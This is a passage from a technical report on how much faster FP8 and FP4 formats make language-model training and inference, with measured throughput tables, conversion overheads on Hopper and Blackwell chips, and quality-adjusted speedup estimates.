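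*MOSS* (2025) argues that rescaling can cancel all of FP8's advantage. It puts the speed of the H100's general-purpose units at 1.6% of the FP8 peak, about half the 3% that follows from Sul's figures. Using the FP8 peak with sparsity would give a ratio close to 1.6%, so *MOSS* probably overstates the relative time rescaling takes by a factor of about two.

Rescaling in software would be even slower on Blackwell, the generation of the B200. Its matrix units are more than twice as fast as Hopper's, but its general-purpose units are only a third faster, so with blocks of 32, rescaling would take 1.76 times as long as the multiplication. Blackwell also keeps partial sums in a separate on-chip memory, so the program would have to move them out and back each time it rescaled them. Cursor's engineers tried several versions of this approach, and none was faster than FP8 on the older Hopper chips.

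Blackwell avoids the problem because its matrix units apply the scaling factors during the multiplication. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) notes that the matrix instruction takes one factor per 32 values for the MX formats and one per 16 for NVFP4. AWS documents a similar instruction for its Trainium chips.

Block scaling slows multiplication even when the hardware performs it. In Cursor's tests on the B200, plain FP8 multiplication reached 3,200 trillion operations per second. The rate fell to 3,040 trillion when the program reserved on-chip memory for the scaling factors, and to 2,750 trillion with block scaling switched on, which is still about 1.8 times the BF16 speed. For comparison, *Delta-Matching* (2026) cites a speedup of about 1.7 for FP8 multiplication on Hopper with Transformer Engine, NVIDIA's library for low-precision training.

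### Rows, columns and tiles

Computers usually store a matrix row by row, so the bytes of a row are next to each other, and reading down a column means jumping through memory. NVIDIA's *Performance Considerations* lists the directions in which a layer's three multiplications read their matrices. The forward pass reads along the rows. The backward pass reads the layer's input and weights down the columns, and the output's gradients in both directions.

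Hopper can't read FP8 data efficiently by column, so the program must write a transposed copy. BF16 does not have this restriction, so the copy is extra work that comes only from switching to FP8. Wehrstedt says the extra copies also prevent fusion with earlier kernels. However, *Every Attention Matters* reports writing both copies from one fused kernel on the H800, which nearly halved the kernel's running time.

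Blackwell reads FP8 by column without a transposed copy, but MXFP8 still needs two versions of the data. A block of 32 values along a row contains different numbers from a block of 32 down a column, so the scaling factors differ. According to NVIDIA's *MXFP8*, the program must convert each version separately from the original values. Transformer Engine makes and stores both versions at the same time, which takes more memory but avoids converting again later (LMSYS, 2026). Two 1-byte copies take as much space as one BF16 value, so FP8 training doesn't always save memory. In one of NVIDIA's examples for Hopper, a layer takes 6 megabytes in either format.

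Square blocks avoid the second conversion, because a block of 128 by 128 values contains the same values whether the matrix is read by rows or by columns. NVIDIA's *FP8 Blockwise Scaling* uses them for weights by default and keeps the more accurate one-dimensional blocks for the tokens' values. Wang and colleagues avoid the second conversion by using only powers of two as scaling factors, so that changing a value's factor only changes its exponent bits. Their program gives each 128-by-128 square a common factor, shifts the exponents to match and transposes the result. This took between a third and half the time of converting to BF16, transposing and converting back. It also avoids a second rounding, unless a shift pushes a value below the smallest that FP8 can represent.

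Blackwell's matrix units also require the scaling factors in an interleaved order. Sul measured conversion kernels from Transformer Engine and TorchAO, a PyTorch library, at about 5.2 terabytes per second, or 4.4 to 4.5 when he included the time to reorder the factors. Cursor's kernel writes the factors directly in the interleaved order and reached 6.2 terabytes per second. If the chips exchange the data first, the factors have to be reordered after the exchange, because Transformer Engine can't send them in the interleaved order.

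Matrix units work on tiles of fixed size, and a matrix that does not fill its last tile wastes part of it. If an expert receives 130 tokens and the tiles are 128 rows high, the chip does the work of 256 rows. BF16 programs have this problem too, but FP8 can have stricter size requirements. Wang and colleagues had to pad each expert's input to a multiple of 16 tokens. They merged the padding with the step that sorts tokens by expert, which made the two steps up to 1.7 times faster in the forward pass.

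### Conversions around communication

In a mixture-of-experts model, the chips send tokens to whichever chip holds the right expert. Sending FP8 instead of BF16 halves the data, but Wang and colleagues measured a speedup of only about 1.6, which they attribute to the extra messages needed for the scaling factors. Converting before sending and converting back afterwards reduced it to 1.4. These are rounded figures, and their measurements varied considerably:

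| Load and number of chips sharing the experts | BF16 time, milliseconds | FP8 speedup without conversion | With one pair of conversions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest load, 8 chips | 0.54 | 1.65 | 1.00 |
| Largest load, 8 chips | 1.28 | 1.41 | 1.18 |
| Largest load, 16 chips | 2.93 | 1.59 | 1.45 |
| Largest load, 32 chips | 7.33 | 1.70 | 1.63 |

The pair of conversions takes about 0.17 milliseconds in most cases, so it matters less when communication takes longer. Wang and colleagues write that a typical pass has around three such pairs, which could cancel nearly all of the gain from FP8. Their timings support this only for short transfers. With the largest load, three pairs would make FP8 run at 0.89 times the speed of BF16 on 8 chips and 1.24 times its speed on 16 chips.

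They therefore kept the data in FP8 through most of the expert layers, which cut the number of separate conversions from 12 to 2. They timed the training of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, on a cluster of Hopper chips. When 32 chips shared the experts, each chip processed 671 tokens per second in BF16, 644 with FP8 only inside the matrix multiplications, and 779 with the new method. The new method was thus 16% faster than BF16 with 32 chips sharing the experts, and 6% faster with 8. Communication and arithmetic did not overlap in these tests, so any time saved on communication shortened the whole step. They checked quality on a smaller model with 16 billion parameters, where the training loss was almost identical to that of BF16.

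### Chips without the right arithmetic

Some chips can store numbers in a format but have no circuits to multiply in it. Kumaresan (2026), in *RIGEL*, timed matrix multiplication on an Apple M4 Max, a chip for personal computers. FP8 ran at 0.87 times the speed of FP16 for matrices of size 512, 0.93 times for size 1,024 and 0.94 times for size 2,048. If reading from memory had been the limit, FP8 would have been faster, because it reads half as many bytes as FP16. Kumaresan concludes that arithmetic was the limit and that the chip first had to unpack each FP8 value into a wider format.

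The result for size 512 is less certain than the others because the chip switched between two clock speeds during short tests. All the measurements come from one computer with a pre-release operating system. They also don't rule out a gain from FP8 on this chip when memory is the limit, as it often is when a model generates text.

Hopper has no FP4 arithmetic, so programs that store data in FP4 have to unpack it there too. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) combined unpacking, format conversion and layout changes in one kernel, which was 1.6 to 1.9 times faster than separate steps. The complete conversion still ran at a third of the speed of Transformer Engine's FP8 conversion for ordinary layers, but at about 1.5 times its speed for expert layers.

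Conversion can slow a model down more if the unpacked values have to pass through main memory. *Multi-Scale Dequant* (2026) describes a chip that converts 8-bit weights to BF16 in one set of units and multiplies them in another, which triples the main memory traffic. The paper proposes splitting the 16-bit values for the tokens into low-precision parts and multiplying each part by the 8-bit weights directly. Another option is to use an 8-bit format the chip supports. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes converting DeepSeek's FP8 models to 8-bit integers because Huawei's Ascend 910C has no FP8 arithmetic.

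### Which costs can software remove?

| Cost | What software can do | What hardware can do |
|---|---|---|
| Separate conversion passes | Remove most of them by fusion | Faster memory shortens them |
| Transposed FP8 copies on Hopper | Make them faster | Blackwell does not need them |
| Second conversion for column blocks | Avoid it with square blocks or exponent shifts | Blackwell still needs it for MXFP8 |
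| Rescaling after each block | Use larger blocks, or overlap it with multiplication | Blackwell's matrix units do it |
| Unfilled tiles | Merge padding with other steps | Smaller tiles would waste less |
| No arithmetic circuits for the format | Use another format | Add the circuits |

For the layer in Sul's example, fusion could in principle raise the speedup from 1.4 back to nearly 1.8. The preceding kernel would write two 1-byte copies of each value instead of one 2-byte BF16 value, so it would move hardly any more data. Going beyond 1.8 would require a chip with less overhead for block scaling, or coarser scaling, which is less accurate.

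Software improvements can also make a new format look better than it is. Cursor rewrote its expert layers when it moved them to MXFP8, and on the B200 the forward pass became 2.7 times faster and the backward pass 3.5 times faster. The format alone could have made either pass at most about twice as fast on this chip. Better code must have contributed the rest, a factor of at least 1.4 in the forward pass and 1.7 in the backward pass. The BF16 baseline was a direct port of Cursor's Hopper code.

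## How much faster is low-precision training in measured runs?

Training runs in FP8 are usually 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as the same runs in BF16, although the chips' FP8 peak is twice as high. Measured FP4 speedups are mostly between 1.5 and 1.9, while the nominal speedup is 4 or 8. These figures compare throughput in tokens per second and do not account for any loss of quality.

Most of the measurements come from organisations that sell the chips or write the software. NVIDIA timed FP8 training on models with 8 to 405 billion parameters and compared several formats on one model in *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy*. Developers of the open-source AI library PyTorch tested its low-precision features on large clusters. Wright, Shojanazeri and colleagues (2025) used H200s from the cloud company Crusoe in *Accelerating Large Scale Training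 and Convergence with PyTorch Float8 Rowwise*. PyTorch developers used B200s in *Accelerating 2K scale pre-training up to 1.28x with TorchAO, MXFP8 and TorchTitan* and in a joint test with the cloud company Nebius, and GB200s in *MXFP8 Training for MoEs*. Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026) timed their own NVFP4 training method in *Quartet II*.

The last column but one of the table puts the formats on a common scale. It gives the share of the BF16 running time that would produce the delivered speedup if that share sped up by the full nominal factor and the rest did not change. This is Amdahl's law solved for the share:

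**implied share = (1 − 1 / delivered speedup) / (1 − 1 / nominal speedup)**

| Model | Chips | Format | Nominal speedup | Delivered speedup | Implied share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | H100 | FP8, one factor per matrix | 2 | 1.30 | 46% | NVIDIA |
| Llama 3 70B | H100 | FP8, one factor per matrix | 2 | 1.43 | 60% | NVIDIA |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | FP8, one factor per matrix | 2 | 1.53 | 69% | NVIDIA |
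| Llama 3 70B, short runs | 960 to 1,920 H200s | FP8, one factor per row | 2 | 1.34–1.43 | 51–60% | Wright and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B, 2,500 steps | 1,600 H200s | FP8, one factor per row | 2 | 1.30 | 46% | Wright and colleagues |
| Llama 3 70B | Up to 1,856 B200s | MXFP8 | 2 | 1.22–1.28 | 36–44% | PyTorch |
| Llama 3 8B | GB200 | FP8, one factor per matrix | 2 | 1.33 | 50% | NVIDIA |
| Llama 3 8B | GB200 | NVFP4 | 4 | 1.59 | 49% | NVIDIA |
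| Llama 4 Scout | 256 GB200s | MXFP8 | 2 | 1.30 | 46% | PyTorch |
| DeepSeek-V3 671B | 256 B200s | MXFP8, routed experts only | 2 | 1.07 | 13% | PyTorch |
| nanochat, 1.1B | One RTX 5090 | NVFP4 | 8 | 1.85 | 53% | Panferov and colleagues |
| OLMo 2, 3.3B | 8 B200s | NVFP4 | 4 | 1.48 | 43% | Panferov and colleagues |
| OLMo 2, 11B | 8 B200s | NVFP4 | 4 | 1.68 | 54% | Panferov and colleagues |

In most rows the implied share is between 40% and 60%. The true share of time spent in the converted multiplications is probably higher, because conversion work and imperfect kernels keep those multiplications from reaching the nominal speedup. With an implied share of 50%, the speedup is 1.33 when the peak doubles and only 1.6 when it quadruples.

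NVIDIA's figures for Llama 3 8B on the GB200, 1.33 for FP8 and 1.59 for NVFP4, fit this pattern almost exactly. But the two runs differ in more than the number of bits. NVFP4 takes less memory, so each chip could process four sequences at a time instead of two, which raises throughput. NVIDIA also kept the last four layers of the NVFP4 model in BF16, which lowers throughput, while it kept only the first and last layers of the FP8 model in BF16.

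### Why the speedups differ

Larger dense models gain more because they spend more of their running time on multiplication and less on conversion. On the H100, NVIDIA measured a speedup of 1.30 at 8 billion parameters and 1.53 at 405 billion. Panferov and colleagues found a similar trend for NVFP4 on the B200. Across five models, the speedup rose with each increase in size, from 1.48 at 3.3 billion parameters to 1.68 at 11 billion. The trend was weaker for MXFP8 on the B200, where NVIDIA measured speedups of 1.28 to 1.37, with hardly any change between 8 and 70 billion parameters. NVIDIA suggests that the scaling factors for each block add memory traffic in mid-sized models.

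The choice of scaling can affect the speedup as much as the size of the model does. In PyTorch's tests of Llama 3 8B on eight H100s, the speedup was 1.25 with one scaling factor per matrix and only 1.10 with one per row. Finer scaling explains only part of the difference, because the first run also sent its weights between chips in FP8, while the second sent them in BF16. In PyTorch's test of the same model on eight AMD MI300X chips, the speedup was 1.13 with one factor per row. That run kept one of the three multiplications in each layer in BF16, so doubling the speed of the other two would have made the three together only 1.5 times as fast.

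When Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, was trained in MXFP8, the speedup was smaller for the whole run than for individual multiplications. The multiplications in the routed experts were about 1.8 times as fast, including the time for conversion. A complete expert layer, which also has to assign tokens to experts and regroup them, was 1.43 times as fast, and the whole run was 1.2 times as fast. Converting other linear layers too, including the shared expert that every token passes through, raised the speedup to 1.30 times. PyTorch left the output layer in BF16 because low precision harmed training there, and left two of attention's weight matrices in BF16 because they were too small for faster multiplication to make up for the time spent on conversion.

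By PyTorch's calculation, this choice of layers could give a speedup of at most 1.37. If that calculation assumes that the converted multiplications run twice as fast, they took 54% of the BF16 time. If they instead ran 1.8 times as fast, the whole run would be 1.32 times as fast, close to the measured 1.30. Most of the shortfall from the 1.37 maximum therefore comes from the multiplications and their conversions.

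DeepSeek-V3 is the largest model in the table and has the smallest speedup. PyTorch and Nebius started with a BF16 run at 651 tokens per second. They then replaced the standard routine for sending tokens between chips with DeepEP, a communication library from DeepSeek, which raised throughput by 32% to 859 tokens per second. Switching the experts to MXFP8 then raised throughput to 918, for a combined gain of 41%. The MXFP8 step contributed a factor of only 1.07 (918/859).

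PyTorch describes the gains from MXFP8 and faster communication as roughly additive, but the test did not include a run with MXFP8 and the standard, slower communication routine. With the faster routine, MXFP8 saved about 0.075 seconds per thousand tokens. The same saving with the standard routine would have raised throughput by only 5%.

Only the routed experts switched to MXFP8, because PyTorch could not yet use it in the model's other linear layers when the run split them across chips. The experts' narrow matrices measure 7,168 by 2,048, the same shape as in Sul's example, where separate conversion steps reduced a layer's speedup to about 1.4. If that figure applied here, the experts' multiplications would have accounted for a little over a fifth of the BF16 run's time. Wang and colleagues had found that on the older Hopper chips, using FP8 only inside the multiplications made the same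 model slightly slower.

Low precision can also speed up communication between chips. Gu, Liang and colleagues, in *Enabling Float8 All-Gather in FSDP2*, trained Llama 3 70B on 128 H100s and measured a 1.50x speedup. They attribute a fifth of the gain to sending weights in FP8 and the rest to faster arithmetic. The arithmetic alone would then give a speedup of about 1.40x, close to NVIDIA's 1.43x for the same model.

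Some reported speedups include improvements that would also have been available to a BF16 run. Hoang Trong, Karve and colleagues (2024) report a speedup of up to 1.5 times for FP8, but their BF16 baseline divided the model among chips using an older method than the FP8 runs. Software can matter more than the format. On AMD chips, fusing steps in the forward pass made DeepSeek-V3 training 17% faster (PyTorch), a larger gain than MXFP8 gave on the B200s.

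The runs on Crusoe's H200s are a better-controlled comparison. Wright and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B twice on 1,600 chips for 2,500 steps. The BF16 run took 31 hours and 19 minutes and the FP8 run took 24 hours, so FP8 was 1.30 times as fast, although they describe this as a speedup of over 33%. Both runs used a deterministic mode that stops the software from searching for the fastest kernels, which may be why the speedup is lower than the headline 34% to 43% from shorter throughput tests on 960 to 1,920 chips. The speedup on the full 1,920 chips was 34%.

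### Where the time goes in an FP4 run

Panferov and colleagues trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Throughput rose from 28,000 tokens per second in BF16 to 52,000 in NVFP4. The BF16 run already had a utilisation of 92%, so a slow baseline does not explain the gain.

Operations outside the FP4 method reportedly take about 60% of the time in the NVFP4 run. If that run takes 100 units of time, the BF16 run takes 185, and these operations take 60 in both. The converted layers therefore went from 125 units to 40, which makes them 3.1 times as fast, including the time spent on conversion. If the converted layers took no time, the run would still take 60 units, which is 1.67 times as fast as the present NVFP4 run and, coincidentally, also 3.1 times as fast as BF16.

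Their kernel timings allow a more exact estimate. The following table adds up the forward and backward pass times for 8,192 tokens. The total is 154 milliseconds, or about 53,000 tokens per second, which agrees with the measured throughput.

| Work in the NVFP4 run | Milliseconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FP4 multiplications | 33.7 | 22% |
| Conversion and scaling | 20.1 | 13% |
| Attention | 30.7 | 20% |
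| Output layer | 23.3 | 15% |
| Normalisation | 21.3 | 14% |
| Everything else | 24.5 | 16% |

The last four rows add up to 65%. If we use this figure instead of 60%, the time spent in the converted layers falls from 120 units to 35, a speedup of 3.4. The multiplications alone take 22 units, so they became about 5.5 times as fast, but the time spent on conversion offset much of that gain. This calculation assumes that the unconverted steps took the same amount of time in the BF16 run.

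Better kernels could help, but not by much on this model. If the multiplications reached the full nominal speedup of 8 and conversion took as long as before, the run would be about 2.0 times as fast as BF16. If conversion took no time and the multiplications stayed as they are, the speedup would be 2.1. With this set of converted layers, the speedup can't exceed about 2.8. Exceeding that limit would require lower precision in attention or the output layer, or faster code for the remaining steps. Panferov and colleagues expect the unconverted share to fall sharply in larger models.

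On the B200, conversion cancelled the gain in the linear layers of small models. The layers sped up only from 3 billion parameters up, reaching 2.5 times their BF16 speed at 22 billion. The whole-run speedup at 11 billion parameters was 1.68. If the linear layers of that model gained no more than those of the 22-billion-parameter model, they must have taken at least two-thirds of its BF16 run time. Panferov and colleagues call their B200 speedups "disappointingly small" next to the theoretical factor of 4, but note that NVIDIA reports similar numbers.

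### Speedup at equal quality

If rounding harms the model, the extra tokens needed to reach the old quality reduce the speedup:

**speedup at equal quality = throughput speedup × (tokens needed in BF16 / tokens needed in the new format)**

These comparisons usually measure quality by the *loss*, which reflects how badly the model predicts the next token. For FP8, the correction seems to be small. NVIDIA trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, and the loss curves for FP8 and MXFP8 nearly matched those for BF16. In Wright and colleagues' pair of runs, the final loss was slightly lower in FP8, at 2.864 compared with 2.881. In a second comparison on 256 chips, the final losses differed by only 0.1%, so the larger gap in the first pair is probably due to chance rather than a benefit of FP8.

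Other tests of quality were much shorter. The loss comparison for Llama 4 Scout covered about 3,000 steps, or about 6 billion tokens, with one sequence per chip, while the speed test used 16 sequences per chip. PyTorch and Nebius compared losses over 1,500 steps on a 16-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-V3, but timed the 671-billion-parameter model.

Training in FP4 measurably reduces model quality. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) compares two training runs of a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, one in NVFP4 and one in FP8. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% near the end, as the learning rate (which sets how far each step adjusts the weights) decreased.

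Even this result required higher precision in part of the model. The first two and last eight of the model's 62 blocks, or 16% of the linear layers, stayed in BF16. If the other 84% ran four times as fast, the linear layers together would be only 2.7 times as fast. Attention, normalisation and the output layer also kept their original precision. When NVIDIA converted every linear layer, training diverged, meaning that the loss stopped falling and grew. The 12-billion-parameter model remained stable with only the last four blocks in BF16, so keeping fewer blocks in BF16 might recover some of the speed.

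Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared newer NVFP4 recipes with BF16 on two models, each trained on a trillion tokens. Their best recipe combines Quartet II's rounding method with a better choice of scaling factors. Its final loss was just under 1.2% higher than BF16's on a dense model with 8 billion parameters, and just under 0.81% higher on a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion. These gaps are 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. When they repeated NVIDIA's recipe three times, the final losses differed by less than 0.07%, so the improvements are larger than the variation between runs.

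The better recipe still needs BF16 layers. Agrusa and colleagues kept the last 15% of each model in BF16. When they converted all the layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, training diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. Panferov and colleagues' original method converts every linear layer in the main part of the model, and they timed it on the B200 for only several hundred steps. If a full-length run had to keep 15% of those layers in BF16, it would save about 15% less time, and the speedup for 11 billion parameters would fall from 1.68 to about 1.52.

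Short tests can also favour the wrong recipe. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that the recipes that ended up weaker often looked better at first.

NVIDIA's paper also allows a rough estimate of how many extra tokens would offset the higher loss from low-precision training. On an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with BF16, and about 2.5% higher with the simpler MXFP4 format. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. If closing each percentage point of the gap multiplies the tokens needed by 1.36, NVFP4 would need about 1.6 times as many tokens to match BF16, which would cancel its 1.59-fold throughput gain.

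The next table applies the same rate to the newer recipe and adds the alternative of switching to BF16 late in the run. In NVIDIA's test, an NVFP4 run that switched after 8.2 trillion of its 10 trillion tokens ended with the same loss as the FP8 run. All rows use the throughput measured for Llama 3 8B on the GB200.

| Method | Throughput speedup | Extra tokens to match the loss | Speedup at equal loss |
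|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 throughout | 1.33 | None evident | 1.33 |
| NVFP4, 2025 recipe | 1.59 | About 60% | 1.0 |
| NVFP4, 2026 recipe | 1.59 (assumed) | About 45% | 1.1 |
| NVFP4, then BF16 for the last 18% | 1.59, then 1 | None evident | 1.44 |

These estimates are rough because they combine speeds and losses from different models. NVIDIA's pretraining paper reports no running times, and Agrusa and colleagues do not report the speed of their recipe, which adds some conversion work. The exchange rate between data and loss comes from a single experiment on a small model that had already seen a trillion tokens, a point at which further data brings little improvement. A developer might close the gap with less compute by making the model larger. Still, the estimates suggest that, for a fixed target loss, NVFP4 is worth using mainly with a late switch, and that it is then about 8% faster than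 training in FP8 throughout.

The late switch could slow training less than the table shows. NVIDIA found that most of the gap comes from rounding in the forward pass. Moving only that pass to BF16 for the last 18% of training reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with about 6% of all the computation in higher precision. The same arithmetic as before would give a speedup of 1.54. NVIDIA also suggests finishing in MXFP8 instead of BF16, but did not test it.

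One objection to this correction is that users care about what a model can do rather than its loss. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% after training in NVFP4 and 62.62% after training in FP8. Its average on coding tests was 56.7% with NVFP4 and 59.5% with FP8, a difference NVIDIA suspects is noise. In Agrusa and colleagues' three repeated runs, MMLU-Pro scores varied by 6% to 10% of their value, depending on the model, so matching scores are weak evidence that two models are equally good.

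Panferov and colleagues found that benchmark scores dropped when they trained a 1.9-billion-parameter nanochat model with their method. Its prediction error was 1.44% higher than with BF16, and its score on CORE, an average over 22 tests, fell from 34.2% to 32.2%. They estimate the uncertainty at 0.2 percentage points, so noise is unlikely to explain the drop. Unlike NVIDIA's model, this one used FP4 in all its linear layers during pretraining.

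### The nanochat record

A speedrun's time accounts for differences in model quality, because the clock stops only when the model reaches a target score. In the "time to GPT-2" speedrun of nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source project for training small language models, entrants train a model on eight H100s until it beats the CORE score of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. The record in late January 2026 was 3.04 hours. In early February, a run with FP8 cut it to 2.91 hours, a reduction of 4.3% or a speedup of 1.04 times. Blockchain News reports that Karpathy attributed this improvement to FP8.

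nanochat's documentation gives a much higher estimate for FP8, a speedup of about 30% to 40% for training overall, but includes no measurements to support it. The estimate concerns training speed, while the record is the time to reach a target score. The two could differ if each FP8 step teaches the model less. The matrices are also small at this scale, so conversion takes up more of the time than in the larger Llama models, even though nanochat uses the fastest kind of scaling, with one factor per matrix.

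However, the record run changed more than the number format. The model grew from 24 layers to 26, and training tokens per parameter fell from 12 to 8.5. In nanochat, a model's width grows with its depth, so the new model had roughly 26% more parameters. It therefore trained on about 11% fewer tokens and needed about 12% more operations. The run also finished sooner, so it performed nearly 1.2 times as many operations per second as the previous record.

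Neither 1.04 nor 1.2 measures the speedup from FP8 alone. The 1.04 figure includes the effect of changing the model size and training length, which may have helped or hurt. The 1.2 figure doesn't account for quality, and part of it may come from the larger matrices, which use the chips more efficiently in any format. Measuring the speedup from FP8 would require a 26-layer BF16 run trained to the same CORE score.

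## How much faster is low-precision inference?

In published measurements, low precision makes inference anywhere from about a fifth slower to more than four times as fast. The effect depends mainly on how many conversations a chip serves at once and how well the software supports the format.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model first reads the whole prompt (*prefill*) and then writes the answer one token at a time (*decoding*). A model with 8 billion parameters in BF16 has 16 gigabytes of weights. On one H100, reading those weights takes at least 4.8 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for a 1,000-token prompt takes at least 16 milliseconds, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill. To write each token, the chip has to read all the weights again, which takes another 4.8 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes only 0.016 milliseconds. A 500-token answer therefore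 takes at least 2.4 seconds, about 150 times as long as reading the prompt.

The chip can generate the next token for many conversations in a single pass over the weights. The number of conversations is called the *batch size*. The chip also has to read each conversation's *stored context* (the KV cache), which holds the intermediate results that attention needs from all earlier tokens and grows with every new token.

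Prompt reading is not always limited by arithmetic. Li and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models are shifting it towards the memory limit.

### Storing only the weights in 4 bits

*Weight-only quantisation*, or W4A16, stores the weights in 4 bits but multiplies in 16. The name stands for 4-bit weights and 16-bit "activations", the values computed for each token. The model performs the same number of operations, and the chip's 16-bit peak speed still applies. But the chip reads a quarter as many bytes of weights, so it can generate tokens up to four times as fast when reading weights is what limits speed.

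The program gets this speedup only if it doesn't write the expanded weights back to memory. Marlin, a widely used kernel for 4-bit weights, expands each weight in the chip's registers, uses it immediately and discards it. The expansion takes little work. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) explains that placing a 4-bit integer q in the lowest bits of the 16-bit pattern for 1,024 produces the number 1,024 + q. The program can then subtract 1,024 to recover q.

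The speedup from 4-bit weights shrinks as the batch grows. With these weights, the arithmetic intensity for m tokens is about 4m operations per byte instead of m, so it reaches the H100's BF16 ridge point at about 74 tokens instead of 295. Between these two batch sizes, the speedup falls from 4x to 1x.

The following table gives the least possible time per token, in milliseconds, for the 8-billion-parameter model on an H100. The times leave out the stored context and the scaling factors.

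| Batch size | BF16 | 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic | FP8 weights and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 128 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 256 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| 512 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 4.1 |

In this calculation, 4-bit weights are faster than FP8 up to a batch size of about 148, despite FP8's higher peak. FP8 is faster for prompt reading and larger batches.

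Operation counts do not capture any of this gain. The compute multiplier and the ratio of peaks are both 1, so the whole speedup comes from utilisation, which rises from 0.34% to 1.36% at a batch size of 1. The nominal speedup is therefore 1, but the delivered speedup can be nearly 4, whereas in training the nominal speedup from lower precision overstates the delivered one.

Measurements of single multiplications roughly agree with the calculation. *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* (2025) reports that Marlin achieves a nearly fourfold speedup for batches of up to 16 to 32. In *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), the advantage of smaller weights had shrunk at a batch size of 64 and disappeared by 256. Less efficient kernels lose this advantage sooner. The kernels in *MatGPTQ* (2026), which can run one stored model at several precisions, began to slow down at a batch size of about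 32.

Whole models speed up less. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) reviews public measurements for models with 9 to 20 billion parameters and finds speedups of 1.35 to 2.12 times at a batch size of 1. By the implied-share formula, these speedups would result if 35% to 70% of the BF16 running time became four times as fast. The remaining time goes to steps that smaller weights do not speed up, and to any loss of efficiency in the converted multiplications.

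*1-Bit Wonder* gives examples of models that read less data per token but run more slowly. A 12-billion-parameter model with 4.25-bit weights, including scaling factors, reads 6.4 gigabytes per token, while a 4-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights reads 8. If speed depended only on the amount of data read, the larger model would be 25% faster, but it was about 10% slower. A 31-billion-parameter model with 1-bit weights reads only about 4 gigabytes per token and was slower still, because expanding the weights and multiplying in higher precision took longer than reading the weights from memory.

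For long prompts, the review found a speedup of 1.68 for FP8 and 1.42 for 4-bit weights, based on one model on one type of chip. It found no public timings that confirm the predicted advantage of FP8 at large batch sizes for models of this size.

### When FP8 is slower than BF16

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found that FP8 was slower than BF16 at small batch sizes, although the roofline model suggests that it should halve the time per token because it halves the size of the weights. They measured inference time and energy on H100s and B200s with vLLM, a common program for serving language models, and compared FP8 and BF16 versions of the same models at the same batch size. Negative numbers in the table mean that FP8 took less time or energy.

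| Batch size | Change in time per token | Median | Change in energy per token | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | −5% to +26% | +7% | +13% to +56% | +30% |
| 17–64 | −23% to +12% | −12% | −12% to +32% | +1% |
| 65–256 | −18% to +3% | −11% | −29% to 0% | −11% |

At batch sizes of 8 to 16, FP8 was faster in only one of seven comparisons. Chung and colleagues attribute this to FP8's extra conversion and scaling steps, some of which the software had not fused into the multiplications, and to small batches, which use too little of the chip's arithmetic capacity to benefit from a higher peak speed. Small batches explain why FP8 gains little from faster arithmetic, but not why it fails to gain from smaller weights. Another cause may be the fixed time a chip needs to start each small step, which the roofline model leaves out. When each step involves little work, this fixed time can outweigh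 the time saved by reduced memory traffic.

Even at the largest batch sizes, the median time saving of 11% is a speedup of only 1.12 times. At batch sizes of 17 to 64, FP8 usually saved time but used about as much energy as BF16. A chip draws some power even when its circuits are idle, and FP8 left more of its circuits idle at a given batch size.

Small devices show a similar shortfall. In *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 16-bit arithmetic with 8-bit integers on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles. They assumed one user, a prompt of 1,024 tokens and an answer of 16. The speedup was "notably less than the theoretical 2×", because only the matrix multiplications moved to 8 bits and conversion between layers took time.

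Sun and colleagues provide weaker evidence than the energy study. They do not state the size of the speedup, and they estimate most times with a roofline model and measure only the most promising designs. They also predict each model's quality from its architecture alone, so their comparison of the two formats at equal quality leaves out any harm from rounding.

### Differences between software versions

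The same model in the same format can run at very different speeds on one chip, depending on the software. *Silicon Showdown* (2026) timed Qwen3-8B in NVFP4 on an RTX 5090 with two versions of NVIDIA's inference software. The newer version generated 151 tokens per second and the older one 93. The model in BF16 reached 92 with a different program, so NVFP4 was 1.64 times as fast with the newer software and 1.01 times as fast with the older.

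A chip does not always compute in the format named on a model's label. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports that vLLM ran some layers of several models labelled NVFP4 with weight-only kernels, which multiply in 16 bits. Those layers do not benefit from the chip's higher FP4 peak. Actual 4-bit arithmetic can be much faster than weight-only quantisation. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured a 1.58× speedup over BF16 for NVFP4, and 31% higher throughput than with 4-bit weights and 16-bit arithmetic.

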